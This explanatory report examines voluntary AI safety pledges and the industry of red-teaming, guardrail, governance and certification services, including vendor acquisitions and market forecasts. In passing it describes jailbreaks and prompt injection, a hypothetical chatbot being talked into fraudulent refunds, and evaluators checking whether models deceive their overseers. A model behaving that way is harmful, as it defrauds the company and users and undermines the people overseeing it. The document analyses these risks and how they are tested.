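# Voluntary AI Safety Commitments and the Market for Safety Services: Does It Measure Risk or Compliance?

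## How voluntary AI pledges created demand for outside testing

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their systems, protect them from theft and publish what they find. No regulator can fine a company merely for breaking one. They became common in 2023, when chatbots had made general-purpose AI a mass product and few governments had laws covering it. That July, seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Canada, the G7 and the hosts of an AI summit in Seoul drew up their own lists.

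AI companies that pledge outside testing need outside testers, and companies that expect a law want their records in order beforehand. An industry has grown to meet both needs. It is hard to tell from the pledges whether this industry reduces harm or mainly produces proof that companies followed procedures, because most pledges specify actions rather than results.

These pledges, like codes, frameworks and standards, are soft law, meaning they guide conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. Companies buy safety services, or receive them free, to meet such commitments. These services include red-teaming (trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses), evaluation (structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do), guardrail software that screens a system's inputs, outputs or actions, governance software, auditing and certification. Many of them produce assurance,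 which is evidence from a reviewer that should justify confidence that a system or company meets stated criteria.

The criteria for an outside test determine whether it measures compliance or risk. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law, a standard or its own published policy requires. Risk measurement estimates how likely and how severe harm is, and later events could show the estimate to be wrong. This follows ordinary usage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Suppose a developer's policy calls for two weeks of red-teaming by outside biologists before each release. A compliance auditor checks the contract, the dates and the biologists' qualifications, and reports that the company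 followed its policy, which can be true even if the model is dangerous. Someone measuring risk would have to estimate how much more likely a malicious user is to make a pathogen with the model than without it.

Some companies' written policies separate compliance audits from risk measurement. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a third party checks roughly once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. This audit covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In some circumstances, the policy also provides for outside experts to comment publicly on the company's reasoning and the overall level of risk, which is much closer to risk measurement.

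### What the companies promised

The first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies agreed to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias. They also agreed to draw on independent experts and to disclose their red-teaming procedures. Most already ran red teams in-house, but according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, their joint promise to let outsiders test systems before release was new.

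The red-teaming commitment does not require any particular result. The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, but the numbered commitments do not define "safe" or specify any finding that would stop a launch. A company could hire outside red-teamers, learn that its model gave real help with a nerve agent, release it anyway and still have kept the commitment. The omission is understandable, since the drafters described evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry" and it is difficult to set a pass mark for a test that does not exist yet. They also limited the commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded every product the companies were already selling. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023)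 that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, with sixteen signatories, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The commitments include "internal and external red-teaming of frontier AI models and systems", which is close to the wording of the White House list, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies should also consider the results of evaluations "as appropriate, such as by independent third-party evaluators". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

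Unlike pledges that name only an activity, those made by the Seoul signatories also address the level of safety. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risk below them. But each company chooses its own threshold, with outside input, and may define it by the model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. Two signatories could therefore get the same result from the same test and reach opposite decisions, and both would have kept their word. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly.

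### From text to checklist

Sixteen signatories would support only a small market for outside testing. Wider demand comes from documents that any organisation can adopt and whose layout makes them easy to use as checklists.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the most familiar in the United States. It divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and splits each into numbered items, 22 of them in Measure. One Measure item calls for regular assessments involving "independent assessors" or internal experts who did not build the system. A Map item calls for the company to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The framework therefore includes risk measurement, though NIST warns that measurement approaches can be "oversimplified, gamed" or relied on in unexpected ways. But it "does not prescribe risk tolerance",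 so the organisation using it decides how much risk is too much. A buyer who mainly wants to show that it uses the framework can do so most cheaply by going down the numbered items and filing a document against each.

Vendors have begun to build for that use. LatticeFlow AI's *NIST / AI RMF 1.0* is an entry in the software company's catalogue of frameworks, with a layer meant to connect each control to a pass-or-fail evaluation. The entry has no evaluations yet. Listing a framework is quick, but turning "the system fails safely" into a test with a right answer takes research. NIST is also revising the framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, so what the tests must cover may change.

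ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in December 2023, lends itself more directly to certification. It is a management-system standard, like those companies have long used for quality control and information security. It sets out the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation should have for AI, and an outside auditor can certify the organisation against it. The certificate describes the management system and does not include a figure for how often the organisation's AI products hurt anyone.

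The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) requires more than either. It is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These signatories must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each such risk. They must also review their own safety framework at least yearly, checking whether it is adequate to the risks and whether they adhered to it. This is the clearest demand for risk measurement in any of these texts, but a label such as "moderate" counts as an estimate, and hardly any later event could prove such a label wrong. Signatories also write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

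The code makes outside testing nearly obligatory. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions, one for companies that have already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one and one for companies that made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exemption gives the supply of evaluators new legal significance, because a company can comply without one while qualified testers are scarce.

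### Four routes to a purchase

A public pledge leads most directly to a purchase when it contains the word "external". A company cannot do external red-teaming with its own staff, so it has to find a paid contractor, a non-profit or a government institute. It is uncertain how much new testing the pledges caused, because White House officials conceded at the time that some companies were already doing some of what they promised. But a pledge reliably gives a company another reason to make its testing visible, since journalists and academics will later ask for proof.

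The pledges also created demand by leading companies to expect regulation, and this effect was probably stronger. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. White House drafters called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Bruce Reed, then the White House deputy chief of staff, described them as a bridge. A manager reading this in 2023 could infer that red-teaming records would be compulsory in a few years. That has partly happened. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code as cases where governments have begun to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The EU explicitly rewards companies for signing its code. They get less paperwork and "more legal certainty"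 than those that prove compliance some other way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as signatories, but not Meta. Companies that don't sign can still use the text to judge what regulators want. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

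Procurement also puts pressure on AI suppliers that never signed a pledge. A hospital or bank that buys an AI product takes on risks it did not create, and under NIST's framework it should document its controls for third-party AI and monitor them regularly. NIST also noted that a developer may not be open about the risk metrics it used, or may use ones that do not match the customer's. Customers respond by sending the supplier a questionnaire, asking whether it red-teams its models, follows the NIST framework, or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Lawyers encourage this practice; a commentary in the National Law Review treats due diligence on third-party AI tools as a necessity. A supplier that receives fifty such forms a year has good reason to buy one certificate and attach it to all of them. The person reading the completed form can seldom check whether a "yes" is true.

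The last route is legal defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and a published framework gives it a standard to apply even if following the framework was voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring made this point about a later NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity, writing in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the voluntary document could become "a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies, and plaintiffs". This is a forecast by a firm that sells legal advice, and it rests on no decided case. It may still be enough to create demand, because a general counsel who believes it will want dated, signed records from a third party before anything goes wrong.

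### The buyer's sum

A made-up calculation shows what these motives have in common. A company can buy a safety programme now for $200,000. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a law will require such a programme, and that complying late would cost $1 million. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $500,000, so buying early saves $300,000 on average. The purchase makes sense as long as the chance of the law is above 20%.

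This result is sensitive to the assumption that today's programme will fully satisfy a future law. If the programme covers only 40% of the eventual requirements, the expected saving falls to $200,000 and the company is indifferent. Buyers therefore have a reason to prefer services built around official texts, which are the most likely to meet those requirements.

This calculation leaves out the probability that the AI system harms someone. The company would make the same decision whether the programme halved the number of accidents or left it unchanged. If a second vendor offered a thorough programme for $350,000 that satisfied the same law and also cut accidents, the company should, on these figures, turn it down and keep the extra $150,000.

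Liability changes the answer. Suppose the system has a 2% chance in a given year of causing $20 million of damage, which the company must pay for. The thorough programme halves that chance, while the basic one does not change it.

| Choice | Price of programme | Expected cost of late compliance | Expected bill for harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |
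| Basic programme | $200,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Thorough programme | $350,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $550,000 |

The thorough programme is now the better buy by $50,000, but only while the company bears more than 75% of the damage. If victims cannot prove what caused their loss, or a contract shifts the loss to customers, the basic programme is the better buy again.

Insurance could give companies the same incentive as liability to reduce risk. An insurer that charged each client its expected claims would quote $400,000 to the company with the basic programme and $200,000 to the one with the thorough programme. But the insurer has to be able to tell the two programmes apart. If it sets premiums by whether the client holds a certificate, and both programmes come with one, both clients get the same quote, and the premium again doesn't depend on each client's probability of harm. Similarly,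 a certificate that persuades a court that the company was careful reduces what the company pays without reducing the accident rate.

### How far companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

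The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The difference was even clearer between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, whose six members had the six highest scores.

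Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Companies did best, at 92%, on marking audio and images as AI-generated, partly because those with no audio or image models met the indicators automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming exercises covering every risk area named in the commitment. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies like describing capabilities to customers.

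The study is a careful measure of public disclosure, so 53% is not the share of promises kept. A company got a zero when the researchers found no adequate public document, even if it had excellent secret defences for its model weights. Scores could also be too generous, because the researchers credited constructive steps even where other conduct contradicted them. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers acknowledged that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. A company could therefore raise its score just by documenting its existing practices better. The researchers also could not say whether any company had behaved differently because of its pledge.

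There is less evidence about what developers did than about what they published, and the early evidence is not encouraging. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

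### A pledge withdrawn

A company can also withdraw a pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was for two years the best-known attempt to hold an AI company to a level of safety. If a model reached a given capability, such as the ability to give serious help with biological weapons, the company would need matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell short.

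On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. It said its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were out before such studies could finish. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the planned safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Competition was also a major reason. In remarks to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

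How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had thought a real pause unlikely anyway. Existing protections stayed in place, and the July 2026 version of the policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But Anthropic dropped the promise that held regardless of what anyone else did. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will treat the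 change as permission to weaken their own policies.

They nonetheless came to a favourable view overall, partly because the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could trigger enormous costs or a halt. In place of the pause, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger itself. It must obtain outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information important to judging the risk. The new promise is weaker than the old one but requires more outside assessment, so demand for assurance can evidently grow even as commitments become less strict.

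There may be too few outside testers to meet this demand. Anthropic's policy describes external review as an experiment, on the grounds that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Williams and Freund respond that the company could help create such organisations by committing now to use them, which would be "a credible demand signal", and that until then it will be "grading its own homework".

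## Who sells AI safety services, who buys them and what they receive

Anthropic needs outside reviewers who specialize in the most capable models, but most companies that buy safety services never deal with such reviewers. A bank or retailer that builds a product on someone else's model needs other sellers, who test the product by attacking it, filter its traffic, keep its records or certify its management.

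| Line of business | Usual buyer | What the buyer receives | Main readers | Why the buyer returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier evaluation (METR, Apollo Research, Irregular) | Frontier developers, governments | A report on dangerous abilities or behaviour | The developer's safety staff, and the public if the developer publishes it | It has a new model |
| Red-teaming and guardrails (Lakera, HiddenLayer) | Security teams | An attack success rate, a block rate | Security engineers | Attackers find new methods |
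| Governance platforms (Credo AI, OneTrust) | Compliance and legal teams | An inventory of AI systems and an evidence file | Auditors, regulators, large customers | Rules change, and the records are already there |
| Certification (BSI, Schellman) | Companies with cautious customers | A certificate | Customers' procurement staff | The certificate expires |

### One chatbot, four purchases

An energy supplier might want a chatbot to answer questions about bills. It might build the chatbot on a frontier developer's model, let it look up customers' accounts and allow it to issue refunds of up to £50. A fraudster could talk the chatbot into paying refunds or revealing a stranger's address. Even without an attacker, the chatbot could tell a customer who depends on a home ventilator that the company may cut off their power next week.

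The model's developer buys safety tests before the energy supplier is involved. Irregular, a venture-backed company, might test how well the model hacks, and Apollo Research might look for signs that it deceives the people overseeing it. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how long a task a model can finish unaided. Developers give METR access and staff time but pay no fee for its evaluations, whereas Irregular has to win contracts. The developer usually publishes a summary of the findings in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. The energy supplier can learn from it whether the model helps with cyberattacks, but not how it handles questions about refunds or ventilators.

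Commercial evaluators also help developers improve their products. Scale AI, a data and testing company, announced joint evaluations with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could test a model once and choose whether to share the results with governments. Scale AI said developers could also use the results to improve the model's performance before release. Developers may therefore have good reasons, largely unrelated to danger, to return to an evaluator.

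The supplier itself pays for red-teaming. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) describes one such product, from the start-up Dreadnode. The software runs more than 100 known attack methods against a model or an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself). These include jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model reads. The software ranks the weaknesses by severity and maps them to the NIST framework and to a top-ten list from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Suppose a vendor makes 2,000 attempts on the chatbot and 120 succeed. The supplier's security team receives an attack success rate of 6%, with details of each success. The team then installs a guardrail, the vendor repeats the attempts, and ten succeed, a rate of 0.5%.

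Guardrail vendors advertise a block rate, the share of attacks their filter stops, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it stops by mistake. When Check Point (2025) announced that it was buying the guardrail company Lakera, it gave these rates as above 98% and below 0.5%. If a chatbot gets a million harmless messages and 1,000 attacks a month, a filter performing at those limits misses 20 attacks and blocks 5,000 harmless messages. Many of the customers who sent those messages will complain, but some of the 20 attacks may never be noticed. By the time the contract is up for renewal, the vendor will have heard far more about harmless messages being blocked than about attacks being missed, which gives it a reason to loosen the filter.

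Vendors are hard to compare on these numbers. CrowdStrike (2025) advertised "up to 99% efficacy" for a competing filter, based on internal benchmark tests. Palo Alto Networks (2025) offers over 500 specialised attacks, while CalypsoAI produces a risk score from more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month, according to Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*. But one attack method can generate thousands of prompts, so the larger number may not mean a harder test. A test made up of attacks could also easily miss the mistake about the ventilator, so the supplier would probably have to write its own test for that.

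Next the supplier buys a governance platform, perhaps from Credo AI, a specialist, or OneTrust, which began in privacy compliance. The supplier's compliance officer creates an entry for the chatbot, names an owner and a purpose, and attaches both red-team reports as evidence for the relevant items in the NIST framework. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), an interview with an analyst at the research firm, recommends platforms with a central inventory of AI systems, support for the main laws and standards, and tools for collecting "audit-ready documentation". Gartner also expects the software to monitor AI systems and enforce policies while they run.

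There is some evidence that these platforms help, but it is weak. In a 2025 survey of 360 organisations, Gartner found that those with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. Organisations that already take governance seriously are probably the most likely to buy a platform, so the purchase may not have caused the difference. The survey also measured the quality of governance, not the number of people harmed. Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%. A buyer can check that saving at renewal, but by then the records of all its AI systems are on the platform, so leaving would be expensive even if the saving had not appeared.

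Finally, a town council that buys electricity for its offices asks whether the supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supplier hires a certification body such as BSI or Schellman, whose auditors interview staff and sample records from the governance platform. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between, which gives the certification body repeat business. The council's procurement officer sees the certificate and has no reason to ask about the 120 successful attacks. The auditors saw only a sample of the records, although a security engineer could have read about every attack.

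AI assurance providers have few credentials to show buyers. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), Britain's technology department, DSIT, found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the country. The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that the field still has no professional body or agreed competency framework. This makes it hard to choose a supplier. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers, and found that government buyers struggle to judge the quality of providers and often fall back on their own processes.

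### Security firms buy the start-ups

Large security firms have bought many of the start-ups that sold red-teaming and guardrails. Cisco, the network equipment maker, completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in September 2024, according to its *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in July 2025, according to its *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025). In September 2025, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea, and F5 announced plans to acquire CalypsoAI. Check Point has since completed its purchase, according to *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation*.

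CrowdStrike announced two more deals on 2 November 2026, to acquire Dreadnode and Fiddler, which monitors AI agents and records what they do. Neither deal had closed by then. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives an estimated price for Lakera and lists three other purchases: Aim by Cato Networks, Prompt Security by SentinelOne and Apex by Tenable.

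Some start-ups have stayed independent or found other buyers. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, 2026). Anaconda, which supplies tools for data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

Customers probably judge a guardrail differently when it is sold inside a security bundle. A head of security who already uses one firm's products for laptops, networks and cloud systems can add the guardrail to the same contract. Leidos, a government contractor that partners with both Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI, welcomed their deal because customers could now rely on "a single vendor", according to a statement Palo Alto Networks published. Few customers would drop a whole platform because one filter in it was mediocre, so a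 renewal is weak evidence that the guardrail works.

A bundle can also protect more systems. Cisco planned to build Robust Intelligence's technology into its existing network and security products, where it could inspect all of a customer's AI traffic. This would cover small internal chatbots that nobody would have bought a separate guardrail for. But the protection is generic. Cisco later promoted "one set of AI security and safety guardrails" that works for every application, and such a set is unlikely to include a rule about ventilators. Gartner's analyst similarly warned that consolidation among governance platforms may leave products that no longer meet users' particular needs.

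Security firms also tend to define harm as something an attacker causes. Cisco maps its tests to OWASP's list and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. But Cisco also tests for toxic and unexpected outputs, and Fiddler's software flags made-up answers. The lists make it easy to report which known attacks a product covers, but they also make unlisted harms harder to notice.

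The same firm now often sells both the test and the remedy. Palo Alto Networks describes its protective platform as "continuously validated" by its own automated red-teaming. Combining the two has a technical advantage, since the firm can add each newly discovered attack to its filter. Lakera, for example, runs a public game called Gandalf in which players try to trick a model, and Check Point credits it with supplying more than 80 million attack patterns. But the seller also chooses which attacks to run against its own filter, and it would lose sales if the filter regularly failed the test. A customer could avoid this conflict by buying the test from a competitor, but would lose the convenience of buying both from one firm.

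Better controls may also lead companies to use more AI. Otto reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, promoted a switch for shutting down AI agents by arguing that companies can use more agents if they are more certain they can stop them. Suppose the switch halves the number of accidents per agent and a company triples its number of agents. The company then has 50% more accidents, even though the product did what the vendor promised.

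### How large the market is

Estimates of the market's size differ enormously, mostly because they count different things.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2024 | Value added by all UK firms supplying AI assurance | £1.01 billion |
| DSIT, 2024 | Value added by specialised UK firms only | £0.36 billion |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Worldwide spending on AI governance in 2026 | $492 million |
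| Gartner, August 2026 | Worldwide spending on AI governance platforms in 2026 | $275 million |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Worldwide spending on securing AI in 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| Modelling cited by Karner and colleagues | Worldwide AI assurance technology in 2030 | $276 billion |

The British count is the most detailed, though it is now two years old. In November 2024 DSIT reported that 524 firms supplied AI assurance. Only 84 of them specialised in it, up from 17 in a study the year before. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. DSIT left out non-profits and academic institutes because they do not provide commercial services, so an evaluator like METR would not be counted. The £1.01 billion is gross value added, roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms, so it cannot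 be compared directly with a forecast of customers' spending.

Gartner (2026) uses a narrower category, spending on securing AI, which it forecasts will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The category consists of software and platforms, so it seems to exclude fees for human red-teaming and certification audits. It also excludes ordinary security products that use AI to catch attackers, according to Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture*. DSIT's figure for Britain alone is about $1.3 billion at 2024 exchange rates, nearly half of Gartner's worldwide total for 2026. DSIT used a much broader definition, so this comparison almost certainly overstates Britain's share of the market.

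Even within Gartner's total, it is hard to tell what customers are buying. Gartner names four main segments for 2026: application security ($508 million), control of how employees use AI ($433 million), governance platforms ($275 million) and gateways that manage AI traffic ($251 million). But the largest entry is "other", at $1.37 billion, or 48% of the total. Securing AI accounts for only about 1% of Gartner's forecast for all information security in 2026, which Software Strategies Blog gives as $247.5 billion.

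Gartner's two forecasts for AI governance also differ widely. In February it expected spending of $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of about 19% a year. By August it forecast $275 million for governance platforms in 2026, growing 68% to $462 million in 2027. The August figure for 2027 is lower than the February figure for 2026. Gartner may have changed its definition or revised its view, and neither announcement reconciles the numbers. An investor could describe the market as large and growing steadily or as small and growing very fast, depending on the forecast cited.

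Long-range forecasts deserve even less confidence. Frontier Economics, which did the British count, projected in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at its recent rate. A year later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* started from the same 2024 estimate but put the possible total at more than £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much, assuming that Britain removes barriers to wider adoption. The $276 billion forecast for 2030, which Karner and colleagues repeat from earlier modelling, is about 36 times Gartner's figure for securing AI in 2028. Two years of growth could not plausibly explain that gap, so the two forecasts must cover different markets.

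These forecasters also have an interest in the industry. Gartner sells research to technology vendors, and it used its August announcement to advertise a service that helps them track their market share. DSIT commissioned its count as part of a policy to grow the British assurance industry. These interests do not make the numbers wrong, and a firm concerned only with promotion would probably not have published Gartner's lower August figure for governance platforms. But when vendors quote these numbers to investors, the source is often a firm that sells to vendors.

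### Regulation or cyberattacks

Gartner's explanation for the growth varies by product. In February it attributed demand for governance platforms to regulation, predicting that AI rules would extend to 75% of the world's economies by 2030. In August it attributed growth in AI security to cyberthreats and weaknesses in third-party software. Judging by the product labels alone, governance platforms account for about 10% of the 2026 total. Application security and gateways, the segments most clearly aimed at attacks, account for 27%. The "other" category is too large to allow a proper split between demand driven by regulation and demand driven by attacks.

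The labels probably understate the influence of regulation, because vendors sell security products partly as a source of records. Help Net Security reports that CalypsoAI advertised audit logs that make it easier to comply with European privacy and AI rules. When it announced the Fiddler deal, CrowdStrike (2026) promised that customers could prove an agent "stayed within its task". Security firms are also adding governance features. In a 2026 upgrade, Cisco combined red-teaming and guardrails with an inventory of AI software components. The total also covers only software, so it leaves out certification and much consultancy, which probably depend more on rules. However, Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner dropped regulatory volatility from its list of leading security trends during 2026 and treated it instead as part of the security chief's general duties. Fear of attacks therefore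 looks like the stronger motive for buying software, though many customers will be buying protection and compliance records together.

Buyers of assurance services are harder to classify, because DSIT found that most of them wanted to limit reputational damage, which can follow from a breach, a fine or a news story about a customer without power. It also found that 94% of UK businesses were familiar with compliance audits but only 35% with red-teaming. Companies tend to buy what they already understand, so this favours audits over red-teaming even where an attack is the bigger danger.

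The motive for a purchase affects what the buyer later learns. If the energy supplier buys a guardrail to stop refund fraud, it will see from its accounts if the guardrail fails. But it may never find out whether the chatbot was safe if it buys a governance platform to satisfy a regulator and the regulator is satisfied.

Legal pressure can still create demand for real measurement. Karner and colleagues describe how British police, before extending their use of live facial recognition, outsourced independent tests of its accuracy and bias to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Policing is highly regulated, and a false match can contribute to a miscarriage of justice, so police needed evidence of the system's error rate that would stand up to scrutiny.

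## The case that the market builds the capacity to measure risk

The police could order that test only because somebody already knew how to measure a face-matching system's mistakes. Frontier developers had no such settled method for many of the dangers they promised in 2023 to look for. A legislature can quickly require biological-weapons tests for every powerful model, but it takes much longer to train people to run those tests and to write questions that separate a dangerous model from one that merely answers factual questions well. If the law takes effect before qualified testers are available, companies will buy whatever testing is on sale or claim an exemption, like the one in the EU's code for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

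The best defence of the voluntary market is therefore that it trains the testers. Pledges gave them early customers and early access to unreleased models, and later laws can make use of what they learned. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, so its future auditors have about a year left to practise. Some governments are helping them through NAAIMES, a network that published guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026 on matters such as how to choose tests and draw out a model's full capabilities (NAAIMES, 2026).

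Defenders of the market also expect private assessors to improve faster than a public agency would, partly because the private sector has more money for research. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) pointed out that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion. Another reason is that the people who best understand AI systems mostly work for the companies that build them. Clark and Hadfield hoped a market for regulation would draw some of them away from those companies, and imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team becoming a start-up.

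Something like this has happened. Beth Barnes, who had worked on evaluation at OpenAI, founded METR. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for independent audits of frontier developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). But both organisations are non-profits, so a sense of mission seems to have been enough in these two cases, whereas Clark and Hadfield expected people to leave for profit as well.

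### A market that government designs

Clark and Hadfield's proposal is the most developed version of this view. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they first published the proposal and now works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate. They updated it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026).

Under their plan, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve that target. Every car company must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which one and switch. The private regulators can write rules, demand data and impose fines. The government monitors the accident rate among each regulator's clients, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly.

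Suppose the government allows two serious crashes per million miles. One regulator charges $1 million a year and inspects each car's software by hand. Another charges $400,000 and uses a program to detect risky driving in the cars' data. If the cheaper regulator's clients crash 1.5 times per million miles, it keeps its licence and will probably take its rival's customers. If they crash three times per million miles, it should lose its licence however little it charges. The regulators compete to find cheaper ways to reach the required level of safety, and the government doesn't allow them to compete by lowering that level themselves.

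This is harder to arrange for dangers that nobody can count. Hadfield and Clark give the example of red-teaming frontier models for biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. To get a licence, a company would have to convince a panel of experts that its work "warrants high confidence" that a model will not help terrorists make certain toxins, even under the best available attacks. The panel would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as methods improve.

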